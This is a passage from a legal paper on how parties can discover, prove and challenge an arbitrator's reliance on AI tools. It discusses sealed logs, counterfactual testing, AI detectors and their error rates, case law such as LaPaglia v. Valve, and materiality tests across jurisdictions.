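Stewart's survey of 168 legal disputes about algorithmic decisions is the nearest thing to statistics on access. Among the 120 disputes that had ended, challengers succeeded in 101 of the 109 where they obtained at least some evidence about the system, and in one of the 11 where they obtained none. Four of the challengers who lost without access had received detailed explanations. Stewart warns that the pattern almost certainly reflects selection, because lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove and strong cases are more likely to win disclosure. One person coded all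 the cases, and the paper's figures are not fully consistent. Excluding the six cases about online platforms, it reports a 97 percent success rate for challengers with full access, but its table implies 45 out of 45. Confidential arbitrations are largely missing. The survey is consistent with the idea that explanations help little without evidence, but it can't show how much access would improve the odds of annulling an award.

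### Inspection without full disclosure

A court does not have to choose between handing over every prompt and revealing nothing.

The judge could read the exchange alone. This protects the deliberations and the vendor, but the losing party cannot comment on what the judge saw, which repeats the unfairness the party complains of. The judge may also miss something important, because a price of 40,000 euros a day looks harmless to anyone who does not know that neither side proved it. The judge could reduce the problem by letting the party submit questions in advance and then answering them without quoting the exchange.

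A neutral expert could do this better in a large case, since comparing hundreds of outputs with the parties' submissions takes time. The expert could report whether the tool supplied any fact, authority or argument that appears in the award but in neither side's case, and whether the arbitrator asked the tool who should win. The arbitration provider JAMS already has similar rules for disputes about AI systems, under which experts inspect the system in a secure environment, but those rules concern the parties' technology. The expert's fee would also be hard to justify in a small dispute like the ones the AAA's AI Arbitrator handles.

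Neither method works if the arbitrator has deleted the exchange. A sealed log would solve this. The arbitrator would deposit the prompts, outputs and dated drafts with the arbitral institution when signing the award, and the institution would open them only if a court ordered it. A cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the files, would show whether anyone had edited the log later, because the code changes if the files are altered. The ICC already examines draft awards before arbitrators sign them, so it could collect the log at the same time.

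However, a log is evidence only of the conversations it records, and an arbitrator can hide a conversation by using a private account. The institution is also a poor custodian of the logs if it supplies the tool, as the AAA does. Still, most arbitrators are probably careless at worst, and routinely depositing the logs would catch that.

### A right to test the system

Stewart proposes a different kind of access, *counterfactual interrogation*. The affected person submits modified inputs to the system and sees whether the result changes, without looking inside it. Huang and Grote suggested something similar, but Stewart sets out the procedure in detail:

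1. The person requests access within 30 days of an adverse decision in which an algorithm played a material part.
2. The organization provides a test version of the same model that made the decision, and the person may submit up to 50 queries.
3. The person has grounds for appeal if a change that should not matter reverses the outcome or moves the score by more than a set amount.
4. The organization must then justify the difference. It must keep its logs for three years, and missing evidence counts against it.

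In Stewart's example, a hiring program scores Maria, who is 58, at 0.42, below the 0.60 she needs. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, the score rises to 0.71, so the employer has to explain why the date matters.

A chatbot's legal opinion is harder to test, because it may vary between runs on the same input. Suppose the buyer suspects that the words "late complaint" in the prompt influenced the answer. If the chatbot favors the supplier in 20 of 25 runs with those words and in 10 of 25 without them, the difference is probably not due to chance. If it favors the supplier in four of five runs with the words and in two of five without them, the difference could easily be due to chance. Testing one suspicion could therefore take all 50 queries.

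The test would also show only what influenced the chatbot's output. Stewart extends the right to advisory scores, arguing that a score either influenced the human decision-maker or had no reason to be included. This argument does not cover an arbitrator who reads the tool's output as a check and rejects it.

The penalty for missing evidence raises a more serious problem in arbitration. Stewart has in mind an employer or bank that is penalized for losing its own logs. But if an arbitrator deletes the AI chat, the winner would lose the award despite knowing nothing about the deletion. A court could fairly impose that result if the parties had agreed on a log and the arbitrator ignored the agreement. Without such an agreement, the penalty would be unfair to the winner.

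No arbitration law yet gives parties a right like this. For a general chatbot, it would require the vendor's help, because vendors withdraw old models and the arbitrator cannot preserve them.

### Deadlines and lost objections

A party has to do all of this quickly. The Model Law allows three months from the day the party receives the award. England allows only 28 days and Switzerland 30. An English party that waited until the last day of Stewart's 30-day window to ask for access would already have missed the deadline for its challenge. Elsbury waited more than a year and a half for an order requiring the tax authority to answer yes or no.

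A party that suspects AI use should therefore write to the arbitrator and the institution as soon as it has the award, ask them to preserve the records, and file its challenge before it has all the material it wants. *Fleetwood* shows the advantage of filing early, since the club learned of the arbitrator's emails only after it had gone to court.

A party that discovers a problem late can sometimes still bring a challenge. English courts can extend the 28-day limit, and they consider how long the delay was and whether the party acted reasonably. In *Move v. Citigroup*, the case of the arbitrator without a law license, the Ninth Circuit held that a court can suspend the American three-month limit when fairness requires it. But Move could prove that the arbitrator had lied, and a party with only a vague suspicion that took a year to form is unlikely to get the same extra time.

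A party can also lose its right to object before there is an award. Under section 73 of the English Act, a party that continues to take part in an arbitration without promptly objecting to an irregularity cannot raise it later, unless it did not know of the grounds and could not have discovered them with reasonable diligence. Mayer Brown cite *Thyssen Canada v. Mariana Maritime* (2005) to show how strictly courts apply this to complaints about fabricated evidence. They also think section 73 cannot apply if the tribunal first introduces invented authorities in the final award, since the proceedings are over by then.

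Disclosure can therefore both help and hurt the turbine buyer. If the arbitrator announces in the first procedural order that a research tool will look for case law, and the buyer doesn't object, it can hardly complain about that research later. But the buyer has not agreed to let the tool write the decision, because nobody told it that would happen.

The outcome is less clear if the arbitrator disclosed nothing and the buyer never asked. The supplier could argue that the guidance has encouraged this discussion since 2024, so a diligent party would have raised it. The buyer has the stronger argument, at least on delegation, because nearly every text in the table that deals with arbitrators' use of AI tells them not to delegate the decision, and a party should be able to assume that its arbitrator is deciding the case.

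The buyer loses nothing by asking, though, and the first case management conference is the natural time to do it. The buyer can ask whether the arbitrator intends to use AI, for which tasks, and whether the arbitrator will keep the prompts and outputs until the deadline for a challenge has passed. If the arbitrator answers in writing that no AI will be used and a chatbot's invented case later appears in the award, the buyer can show the court the false assurance.

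## Proving that the decision-maker relied on AI

An arbitrator's written promise not to use AI helps a losing party only if the party can later show that the arbitrator broke it. Usually the party has little evidence besides the award, the record of the arbitration and anything the arbitrator accidentally revealed during a break.

### Use, reliance and delegation need separate proof

Evidence that an arbitrator used AI does not establish that the arbitrator relied on it, and even reliance is not necessarily delegation of the decision. Lord Justice Birss of the English Court of Appeal has said publicly that he had ChatGPT summarize an area of law for a judgment he was drafting, and called it "jolly useful". His statement conclusively proves use, but a judge who checks such a summary and decides the case himself has delegated nothing and may not have based any ground of the decision on it.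 Jeanniot, the Quebec arbitrator, conceded more when he told a trade publication that a tool had supplied authorities he did not check, but he maintained that he had written the award himself.

Each step adds uncertainty. Suppose a court is 80 percent sure that an arbitrator used a chatbot, and thinks that 60 percent of arbitrators who use one in this way rely on it. The probability of reliance is then 0.8 × 0.6, or 48 percent, just short of the civil standard of proof. If half of those who rely on it also delegate, the probability of delegation is 24 percent.

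The table ranks the main kinds of evidence by how well they prove use.

| Evidence | Use | Reliance | Delegation | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admission or log | Conclusive, or nearly so | Strong if it includes the output | Strong if the arbitrator asked who should win | An arbitrator may play down the tool's role, and a log may be incomplete |
| Leftover chatbot text | Very strong | Moderate | Weak | The tool only edited the arbitrator's own text |
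| Invented authorities | Strong | Strong on that point of law | Weak | The arbitrator copied them from someone else |
| Style | Weak to moderate | None | None | Habit, or an editor |
| Facts from outside the record | Weak | Strong, but the source may not be AI | Weak | A web search or the arbitrator's own memory |
| Speed | Weak | None | Weak | Hard work, or a template |

The order would change if the table ranked evidence by its value in a challenge. A fact from outside the record is weak evidence that the decision-maker relied on AI, but it may be enough for a party complaining that it had no chance to respond to that fact.

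### A sentence the judge forgot to delete

In June 2025, a criminal judge in the Argentine province of Chubut sentenced a man to two and a half years in prison for robbery. An appeal court in the town of Esquel annulled the conviction that October. Giammalva (2026) quotes the line that revealed the judge's use of AI, which in English reads, "Here is point IV re-edited, without citations and ready to copy and paste".

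It is hard to explain that sentence without a chatbot, but what the chatbot did is less certain. "Re-edited" implies an earlier version of point IV, which either the judge or the chatbot could have written. If the judge wrote it and only wanted the citations removed, the chatbot only copy-edited it. But if the chatbot wrote both versions, the judge may have left the reasoning to it too.

The appeal court evidently saw more than careless editing, since the headings in the official summary, CIJur's *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A* (2025), include human control, the duty to give reasons and the "natural judge" (the right to be tried by the judge the law designates). A later judicial opinion on the annulment was more skeptical, on the grounds that conjecture or uncertainty about how a judge wrote a judgment should not make it void. That objection has some force here, because the leftover sentence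 shows that the judge used AI but not whether he decided the case himself.

Another Argentine court made a similar distinction in August 2026, when a lawyer filed an appeal with fragments of a chatbot conversation still in it. According to Diario Judicial's *Noticias del día* (2026), the criminal appeal court in Morón found that the lawyer had used generative AI, but held that this was not an independent ground of nullity. A lawyer does not decide the case, so the ruling is only a loose guide to how the court would treat a judge's use of AI.

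### Eleven discrepancies and no finding of AI use

The court in Quebec concluded from invented authorities that the arbitrator had used AI and delegated his authority. Three months later, a South African judge with somewhat similar evidence declined to find that the decision-maker had used AI at all.

In *FJL v TGO* (2026), a case in the High Court of South Africa, divorced parents disagreed about their children's school. An acting judge ordered that the children stay at their private school while the father tried to appeal. The father's lawyers then checked the judge's citations. Both sides agreed on eleven discrepancies, although the table in the judgment has twelve entries. One case, *Lubbe v Volkswagon SA*, did not exist, and the judge had cited it in five paragraphs. The other cases were real, but he had given a wrong reference or attributed to the case a passage from somewhere else.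 He had also credited some of the incorrect references to a junior lawyer for the mother, but that lawyer had supplied none of them.

Two of the three appeal judges upheld the order without discussing AI. The third, Judge Opperman, called AI "the most plausible explanation" for at least the *Lubbe* reference, but made no finding. The acting judge had not had a chance to explain himself, and she thought it would be improper to ask him in private. She left the matter to the profession's disciplinary body.

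Opperman instead accepted a narrower argument from the father's lawyer. The acting judge had applied law that did not exist or that came from the wrong cases, so the appeal court could consider the matter afresh. The father therefore obtained a fresh decision without proving AI use, but Opperman reached the same result as the acting judge.

Several differences help explain why Sheehan went further than Opperman. Sheehan could not decide the Quebec dispute himself, whereas Opperman could correct the reasoning and keep the order. All five of Jeanniot's authorities were fictitious, compared with one in the South African case. The applicants had also named Jeanniot as a party, so he at least had notice of their allegations.

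Opperman's caution is still useful. A person can easily type the wrong page number, and two of the South African errors involved confusing one *Knoop v Gupta* judgment with another. A complete reference to a case that never existed is much harder to produce by accident, but the acting judge could have copied it from the memo of a researcher who used AI.

A party may need less proof if it wants only temporary relief. Opperman mentions *Molawa v Matjhabeng Local Municipality*, in which a court paused disciplinary proceedings after the person running them cited authorities that did not exist. The pause was to last until a court reviewed the rulings, so nobody yet had to prove where the citations came from.

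### LaPaglia v. Valve

John LaPaglia bought games on Steam, Valve's online store, and claimed that Valve had overcharged him by breaking competition law. His estimated loss was $3,266.72. The arbitrator, Michael Saydah, heard the claim together with those of 22 other customers over ten days in December 2024, and rejected it on January 7, 2025. LaPaglia could not point to any invented authorities in the decision.

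In *Petition to Vacate Arbitration Award*, Morrow (2025) asked a federal court in California, on LaPaglia's behalf, to vacate the award. She argued that Saydah had combined the claims without LaPaglia's consent, that he had excluded an expert report on Valve's market share, and that he had "outsourced his adjudicative role" to AI. She offered four kinds of evidence for the third argument.

The first was what Saydah said to the parties during breaks in the hearing. He told them that he had used ChatGPT to save time writing a short article about an aviation club. He also said that he was leaving soon for the Galápagos and wanted to finish the case first. These remarks show that he knew the tool and was in a hurry, but not that he used it to write the award, since many people who would let a chatbot write a club article would never let it write an award.

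The timing of the decision in *LaPaglia v. Valve* is weaker evidence of AI use than it seems. Saydah, the arbitrator, issued 29 pages fifteen days after the parties filed their last brief on December 23, which is about two pages a day over a period that included Christmas and New Year. The hearing had produced a 2,000-page transcript, but he had sat through the testimony and could have started writing before the last brief arrived. *5 Takeaways from LaPaglia v. Valve* (Shmatenko, 2025) reports Valve's reply that he might have used a template or worked through the holidays.

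Morrow then pointed to statements in the award that had no source and, she said, no basis in the record. In one, Saydah wrote that Roblox, a gaming platform, was innovating with "more mature content like horror elements paying off". Morrow replied that Roblox is a children's game without horror elements, and that AI tools often mix up facts in this way. But Roblox hosts user-made games, and some popular ones, such as *Doors*, are horror games, so Saydah's sentence is clumsy but not clearly false.

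A different sentence is more suspicious, for a reason Morrow did not give. Saydah wrote that "just last year" Sony and Microsoft had agreed to explore cloud gaming on Microsoft's Azure service. The companies announced that plan in May 2019. Nobody writing from scratch in January 2025 would call that last year, so the sentence probably comes from something written in 2020. A language model could have reproduced it from its training data, but Saydah could also have copied it from an old article, so even this sentence does not prove that he used AI.

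The last piece of evidence came from a law clerk, who gave ChatGPT the Roblox paragraph and asked whether a human or an AI had written it. ChatGPT answered that the awkward phrasing, redundancy, incoherence and overgeneralizations suggested AI. That answer is almost worthless as evidence, because a general chatbot keeps no record of what other people's chatbots have written, and nobody had measured how often it answers this question correctly. The flaws it listed could just as easily come from a human lawyer.

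Valve argued that the clerk's question was LaPaglia's only evidence of AI, according to its court filing in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence"*. That argument leaves out the unsourced facts, which were the stronger part of LaPaglia's case. Valve also pointed out that an arbitrator had recently sanctioned LaPaglia's lawyer in the arbitration, William Bucher, for a brief with AI-fabricated citations. Bucher said that an associate had used AI without his knowledge.

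Morrow's petition also misattributed a passage about delegation to an 1853 Virginia case. The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, traced the passage to a note about other cases in an old printed volume, which a legal AI company had reproduced online. So a quotation can be real even if it does not appear in the case cited for it.

LaPaglia might have done better to complain only that he had no chance to answer the unsourced facts. Section 10(a)(3), on prejudicial misbehavior, would not have required him to prove where Saydah got them. He would still have had to show prejudice, and Morrow herself had called the Roblox remark "only tangentially related" to the dispute.

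In *Lapaglia v. Valve Corporation* (2025), Judge Ruth Bermudez Montenegro of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California dismissed the case on December 9 for lack of jurisdiction, without reaching the argument that the arbitrator had used AI. The parties came from different states, but a federal court can hear such a case only if more than $75,000 is at stake. The award was for zero dollars, and LaPaglia's claimed damages came to only $9,800.16 even when tripled. LaPaglia replied that he could win more than $75,000 in legal fees if the arbitration reopened. Mealey's reported in *No Federal Jurisdiction Where Arbitrator Allegedly Used AI, Game Company Says* (2025) that Valve had told the judge not to "look through" the petition to hypothetical fees, and she agreed.

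A consumer with a small claim may therefore have to take suspicions of this kind to a state court. Valve had already gone to a state court in Washington, which reportedly confirmed the award in June 2025. Montenegro repeated the general rule that the party seeking vacatur bears the burden of establishing a ground for it.

### Who wrote the Yukos awards

Before chatbots existed, Russia hired Carole Chaski, a forensic linguist, to find out how much of the awards in the Yukos case the tribunal's assistant, Valasek, had written. She used stylometry, which compares a disputed text with known writing by each possible author, looking for habits, such as sentence structure, that writers rarely control deliberately. Chaski concluded with more than 95 percent certainty that Valasek had written about 79 percent of the section on preliminary objections, 65 percent of the one on liability and 71 percent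 of the one on damages.

The Dutch courts did not have to decide whether Chaski was right. The court of first instance annulled the awards in 2016 on the ground that the tribunal lacked jurisdiction, and Bird & Bird's *Yukos the saga continues* notes that the court left the complaint about Valasek undecided. The Hague Court of Appeal, which reinstated the awards, assumed that Valasek had written substantial parts of them. The litigation ended on October 17, 2025, when the Dutch Supreme Court dismissed Russia's final challenge, according to the law firm De Brauw (2025).

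Russia relied on Chaski's percentages, which measured authorship, but the court in The Hague wanted to know who had made the substantive decisions. Even a party that could prove conclusively that a chatbot wrote 70 percent of its award would face the same difficulty there. It would have a better chance in Quebec, where Sheehan treated writing the reasons as part of deciding.

Stylometry is also harder to apply to AI. Chaski had a short list of possible authors, whose earlier writing she could study. A model can imitate many styles, including the arbitrator's own if the arbitrator uploads an old award as a sample. The party could compare the award with any public awards that the arbitrator wrote before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. A marked change in style might suggest AI use, but it could also come from a new secretary.

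### What an AI detector can show

Detectors are programs that estimate whether a model wrote a text. Aceris Law's *When Arbitrators Use AI* (2025) asks whether they are reliable enough for courts. The answer depends on the detector and has changed quickly. In OpenAI's tests, its detector caught only 26 percent of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9 percent of human text. The company withdrew it in July 2023. University of Chicago economists Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas tested several later detectors in 2025 and found that the best one made almost no mistakes on longer passages.

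Those results may not carry over to arbitral awards. Arbitrators write formulaic prose, often in a second language, and quote contracts and briefs at length. Some briefs may be AI-written, so a detector could correctly flag a passage that the arbitrator copied from a party. There seem to be no published error rates for detectors on arbitral awards, and figures from 2025 do not cover the models of late 2026.

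Even a known error rate does not tell a court how likely it is that a flagged award contains AI text. The following numbers are only an illustration. Suppose that 20 percent of awards contain AI-drafted passages, and that a detector catches 80 percent of those awards but wrongly flags 10 percent of the rest. Out of 1,000 awards:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contain AI-drafted passages | 160 | 40 | 200 |
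| Contain none | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 240 | 760 | 1,000 |

Of the 240 flagged awards, 160 contain AI-drafted passages, so a flag is right two times in three. If a court accepts these figures and has no other evidence, a flag may be enough to prove AI use on the balance of probabilities.

How often a flag is right depends heavily on how common AI drafting is, which nobody knows for arbitrators. If only 5 percent of awards contain AI-drafted passages, the same detector flags 40 of them and 95 of the others, so only 30 percent of its flags are right. The false alarm rate also matters, and if it is 1 percent and 20 percent of awards are affected, about 95 percent of flags are right.

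A party can also make a detector's result unreliable by searching an award for a passage that the detector flags. Suppose the party tests each of an award's 30 sections with a detector that wrongly flags 10 percent of human-written sections. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in an entirely human-written award is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96 percent. A court should therefore ask how many passages the party tested, and a party that wants to be believed should submit the whole award.

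None of this shows reliance. In the turbine dispute, the arbitrator might decide that the buyer complained too late, write a page of notes and have a chatbot turn them into prose. A detector could correctly flag every paragraph as AI-written even though the chatbot supplied none of the grounds for the decision. It could also miss actual reliance if the arbitrator asked the chatbot who should win and then wrote up its answer in their own words.

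### When nobody disputes that the decision-maker used software

Two Canadian immigration cases, *Haghshenas* (2023) and *Pjetracaj* (2025), concerned Chinook, a program that officers use to process applications for temporary residence. The government acknowledges that its officers use Chinook, so the applicants did not need an AI detector to prove it. They argued that using the program made the procedure unfair, but they lost because, as the Quebec Superior Court noted, the evidence showed that an officer had made the decision.

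According to the immigration department, Chinook is based on Microsoft Excel and displays an applicant's information more conveniently than the main case system. The department says that the program contains no AI and makes no decisions, and that officers always review everything the applicant submitted.

If that is accurate, Chinook resembles a filing system more than an adviser, and we can learn little from the cases about a tool that drafts reasons. Still, a display can influence a decision by what it leaves out, and a general assurance that officers always read the whole file is weaker evidence than a record showing that this officer opened this applicant's documents. In *Haghshenas* the court added that it would review the decision for reasonableness whether or not the officer had used AI. A court that cannot review the merits of an award cannot take that approach.

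The Court of Justice of the European Union approached reliance differently in *SCHUFA* (2023). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a bank a poor score for a woman, and the bank refused her a loan. EU privacy law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. Otherwise people in her position would lose their protection, because the agency could deny making a decision and the bank could not explain the score.

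This test falls somewhere between reliance and delegation. It depends on how much weight the output carried, so a person's signature at the end is not conclusive. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost every case. A court could therefore use the pattern across many decisions as evidence, without needing to know what one bank employee was thinking.

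A party to an ordinary arbitration rarely has such a pattern, because awards are confidential and each arbitrator makes few of them. The AAA could produce one for its AI Arbitrator by counting how often the human arbitrators change the result in the draft. But if they changed none of 200 drafts, the drafts might all have been good. A better check would be to give arbitrators test drafts with deliberate mistakes. If they approved nine out of ten of those, their approval of a real draft would be poor evidence that they had examined it. But the test results would not prove whether they had examined the draft in the losing party's own case.

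### Whether the arbitrator should have to disprove it

The Model Law and the New York Convention put the burden of proof on the challenger, even though the arbitrator has nearly all the evidence about whether and how AI was used. Some would therefore shift the burden. An arbitrator can deny using AI in a sentence or explain how they used it, whereas the losing party may spend months looking for clues and still not know.

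EU equal pay law already shifts the burden of proof in a similar situation. In *Danfoss* (1989), an employer's pay system was so opaque that women could not tell why they earned less. The Court of Justice held that once they had shown that women's average pay was lower across a fairly large number of employees, the employer had to prove that the system did not discriminate. The women could not have been expected to prove discrimination without knowing how their pay was set.

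But the employer in *Danfoss* was a party to the case and had designed the system. In a challenge to an award, the opponent is the winning party, which may know no more about the arbitrator's use of AI than the loser does. If the burden shifted to the winner and the arbitrator refused to answer, the winner would lose the award through no fault of its own. Proving that an arbitrator did not use a chatbot is also hard, since finding no trace of one on a work computer does not rule out use on a private phone. And if a bare allegation were enough to shift the burden, almost every losing party would make one.

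India's Supreme Court has adopted a rule that avoids most of these questions. In a July 2026 judgment that Opperman quotes, it declared that a decision must be set aside if even "an iota" of fake or hallucinated material enters the decision-making. A party then only has to prove that the material is fake and that the decision-maker used it. The judgment concerned courts and tribunals, and the rule doesn't help a party challenge a decision that rests on real cases selected by a chatbot.

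A more balanced approach for arbitration would keep the burden of proof on the challenger but expect the arbitrator to respond to specific evidence. Leftover chatbot text, a cited authority that does not exist, or an important fact that neither side put forward should be enough to call for a response, but a fast award or an odd style should not. The arbitrator could respond by saying which tool they used, what they used it for, and what they had already drafted. If they did not respond, the court could infer that the tool had supplied the passage in question, but it should be slower to infer that the tool had decided the whole case.

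The South African attorney Reynolds's affidavit about his assistant's work shows that giving such an answer need not be burdensome. In *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude* (Milo, 2026), the assistant gives a consistent account, recalling that he based the draft on Reynolds's views and directions. Opperman refused to make a finding against a judge who had not been heard, which also supports asking before drawing a conclusion. The arbitrator's answer would be self-interested, so a court might need the logs to test it.

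### Evidence after invented citations disappear

Jeffrey Hamera, a partner at the law firm Duane Morris, told Law360 that the Quebec arbitrator's use of AI was "a little behind the curve" because the arbitrator had not checked the citations. Other arbitrators will check theirs, and better tools link each citation to a real source. Parties will then no longer find the kind of fake citations that revealed the use of AI and made the Quebec challenge possible.

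An arbitrator who cites a real case for a point it does not support may still raise suspicion of AI use. But lawyers misread cases without AI too, so this is much weaker evidence than a citation to a case that does not exist.

Mistakes that an award shares with AI tools could be more useful evidence than a detector's flag. Suppose the turbines arrived on March 30, but the delivery note is smudged and the award gives the date as March 3. The buyer runs the note through several common AI tools, and they read it as March 3 in eight out of ten attempts. If a careful person would make that mistake one time in twenty, the tools are sixteen times as likely to make it. The flag in the detector example was eight times as likely for an award with AI-drafted passages as for one without. These figures are invented, and the buyer would need a fair estimate of how often people misread the note. Unlike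 the flag, the shared mistake also suggests that the arbitrator took a fact from the tool. That could support a complaint that the arbitrator never read the evidence, although an error of fact is not in itself a ground for annulment.

Time records may also help, and they were central to the complaints about Milo and Valasek. Arbitrators often bill the parties for their time. If an arbitrator charged three hours for reading a 3,000-page file and writing a 60-page award, the party has a much better argument than LaPaglia, who relied on dates. Three hours would hardly be enough to read the file, whoever wrote the award. This argument isn't available if the arbitrator charges a fixed fee and keeps no record of hours.

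Comparing the award with what each side argued will remain useful however accurate the tools become, because relying on a true fact from outside the record can be just as unfair as relying on a false one. But the comparison won't reveal reliance on a tool that uses only the record. If an arbitrator asks such a tool who should win, checks the citations in its draft, signs the draft and bills a plausible number of hours, the award will contain no sign that the arbitrator relied on AI.

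## Whether the AI's contribution must have changed the outcome

A party that proves the arbitrator relied on AI can still lose its challenge if the court thinks the arbitrator would have reached the same result without it. Lawyers call this issue materiality. Some courts ask whether the defect could have affected the outcome, and others ask whether it would have. For a few defects, courts don't consider the effect on the outcome.

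### From "could have" to "would have"

One of the more generous tests comes from the Singapore Court of Appeal's *2012 SGCA 57* (2012), usually called *L W Infrastructure*. An arbitrator had made an additional award at one side's request without hearing the other. The court held that it was enough for the arbitrator to have missed arguments or evidence with "a real as opposed to a fanciful chance" of making a difference. It rejected a stricter reading of an earlier Singapore ruling, which had seemed to require proof that such a breach had "actually altered the final outcome". The court reasoned that if certainty were required, judges would have to put themselves in the arbitrator's place and weigh material the arbitrator never saw. Both sides' appeals failed, according to an editorial note in the Singapore High Court's *2012 SGHC 75* (2012), so the annulment of the additional award stood.

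The Singapore judges considered the English test of substantial injustice (that the tribunal might well have decided differently) stricter than their own. But they also quoted an English textbook by Robert Merkin and Louis Flannery, who say it may be enough that a party lost the chance to make a "reasonably arguable" submission, or even one that was better than hopeless. The two tests may therefore differ less than their wording suggests, and the difference probably matters most for arguments that are respectable but weak.

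Some courts apply the strictest version under the New York Convention. According to Wolters Kluwer, they make the party opposing enforcement show that the outcome *would* have been different. Taken literally, this requires the losing party to prove that it would have won the original case, even though the court isn't allowed to rehear that case.

Hong Kong courts have discretion to uphold an award despite a proven breach. In *Pacific China Holdings v Grand Pacific Holdings* (2012), the Court of Appeal said that a court may do so if it is satisfied that the tribunal could not have decided differently. It added that some breaches may be so egregious that a court would annul the award even then.

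### Switzerland's "formal" right

In Swiss arbitration, it is now misleading to say that a breach of the right to be heard leads to annulment whatever its effect, although lawyers often describe the right in Switzerland as formal in this sense.

The Swiss Federal Supreme Court's *4A_603/2023* (2024) concerned a rabbinical tribunal in Zurich that had issued an award without reasons. Ten months later, at the winners' request, the tribunal issued a much longer "explanation" of what it had ordered. The losing party had never seen the request. The winners argued that the losing party had not said what he would have told the tribunal. The court agreed that a challenger must normally show how the case would have ended differently, because the right to be heard is not an end in itself. It made an exception for him because the tribunal had not heard him at all. Stacher and Mentzer (2024), in *Do hard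 cases make good law?*, find the exception readily understandable. It may not have been necessary, because the court noted, in a passage that the legal research site Omnilex reproduces, that he would have argued that the request came too late, which could have changed the result.

Outside that exception, Swiss law can require a challenger to show that an error materially affected the outcome. Mondaq reports a 2018 decision in which a sports arbitrator admitted a clear factual mistake, but the award survived because the challenger had not shown such an effect. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court's *4A_90/2025* (2025) uses somewhat softer wording, requiring only that the overlooked points could have influenced the result. It also eases the challenger's burden of proof somewhat, because if an award omits an apparently important point, the arbitrators or the winner must justify the omission.

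A party complaining about AI will rarely fit the exception, since the arbitrator usually held a hearing and received the party's briefs. But the party could try to combine the exception with a maxim that the Quebec Superior Court cites, "he who decides must hear". On that view, a litigant is heard only if the person who will decide the case hears them. If software decided the case, the party would not have been heard, even after a two-week hearing before the arbitrator. No Swiss court seems to have ruled on this argument.

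### Defects that need no effect

In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), a mayor who acted as judge received extra pay only when he convicted. The US Supreme Court reversed a conviction despite strong evidence of guilt, without asking whether an impartial judge would have acquitted. American lawyers call such defects structural because they affect the whole proceeding, not just one step. English arbitration law treats apparent bias similarly. In *ASM Shipping v TTMI* (2005), the High Court treated a tribunal's lack of impartiality as a substantial injustice in itself.

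Whether a court should ask if the AI's contribution changed the outcome depends on what the party lost. If the arbitrator took a daily electricity price from a chatbot, the turbine supplier lost a chance to dispute that price. The court can reasonably ask what the supplier would have said. The supplier can answer with market data or an expert's report, but if it has no answer, it lost very little.

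If the arbitrator let the chatbot choose the winner, the buyer did not get the decision by the arbitrator that it had been promised, even if the chatbot was right. A court that asked what the arbitrator would have decided would have to imagine a judgment that nobody made. The Ninth Circuit avoided doing this in *Move v. Citigroup*, where the arbitrator had no law license.

However, courts have not generally treated delegation as structural. The Hague Court of Appeal considered the nondisclosure of the Yukos assistant's role too minor for annulment, and Sheehan's test in Quebec includes the effect on the award. Some caution is justified, because an arbitrator might let software decide a small question, such as the date from which interest runs, and annulling a 200-page award for that would be excessive. A court could avoid this by annulling only the part that the software decided, without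 weighing whether that part was correct.

### One award, seven tests

Suppose the arbitrator in the turbine dispute uploads both sides' complete files to an AI system before reading them. The system drafts an award dismissing the claim because the buyer complained too late. The arbitrator reads the draft, then the files, and agrees with the draft, then writes 25 pages of sound reasons, citing only real authorities and using only arguments the parties made. A log later proves all of this.

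| Test | What the court would ask | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Did the buyer lose the chance to say something that could reasonably have mattered? | Upheld |
| England | Might the arbitrator well have decided differently? | Probably upheld |
| Strict Convention test | Would the result have been different? | Upheld |
| Switzerland | Did the arbitrator overlook something capable of affecting the result? | Upheld |
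| Quebec | Was there a serious breach, and how did it affect the process and the award? | Probably upheld |
| Hong Kong | If there was a breach, could the result have been different, and how serious was it? | Probably upheld |
| Structural defect | Did the arbitrator decide the case? | Depends on how the arbitrator read the files |

The award is hard to challenge partly because most of these tests depend on what the buyer would have added, and here the buyer had already said everything it wanted to say. Its complaint is that the arbitrator would have read the same arguments with a more open mind if the draft had not come first. Testing that complaint means comparing how this arbitrator decided with the draft and how the same arbitrator would have decided without it. The English wording is broad enough to allow that comparison, but the Singapore wording fits it badly because it refers to missing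 arguments or evidence.

Even in England, the buyer would need a close case. If it complained after 48 days under a 30-day clause and had no excuse, almost any arbitrator would have dismissed the claim. But if the supplier had arguably promised to pay anyway, the draft might have changed the outcome.

In Quebec, the award's sound reasons would help a good deal in defending it. In *No Delegation of Judgment*, Dubreuille (2026) reads the Quebec ruling as limited to cases where AI supplied the decision's legal reasoning and the arbitrator did not effectively verify it. In this case, the arbitrator read the files and wrote the reasons.

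The structural test is the only one under which the quality of the reasons doesn't matter much. If the log shows that the arbitrator had the files open for ten minutes, the system made the choice, however good the reasons are. If it shows that the arbitrator read for three days and wrote notes disagreeing with parts of the draft, the arbitrator decided the case, though perhaps with some influence from the system.

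### How far recommendations move professionals

Research supports Chief Justice Menon's worry in *DJP v DJO* that an earlier text can anchor a tribunal. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decision-making, lists anchoring among the biases documented in judges. In a 2006 experiment, German legal professionals rolled loaded dice before choosing a sentence for a shoplifter. Those who rolled high chose about eight months on average, compared with about five for those who rolled low. Since a meaningless number had this effect, a reasoned draft containing a damages figure could presumably have a larger one.

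In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors, all trained in using AI, six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored about 73 percent, while the rest scored about 85 percent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. The doctors could ignore the advice, and many evidently did.

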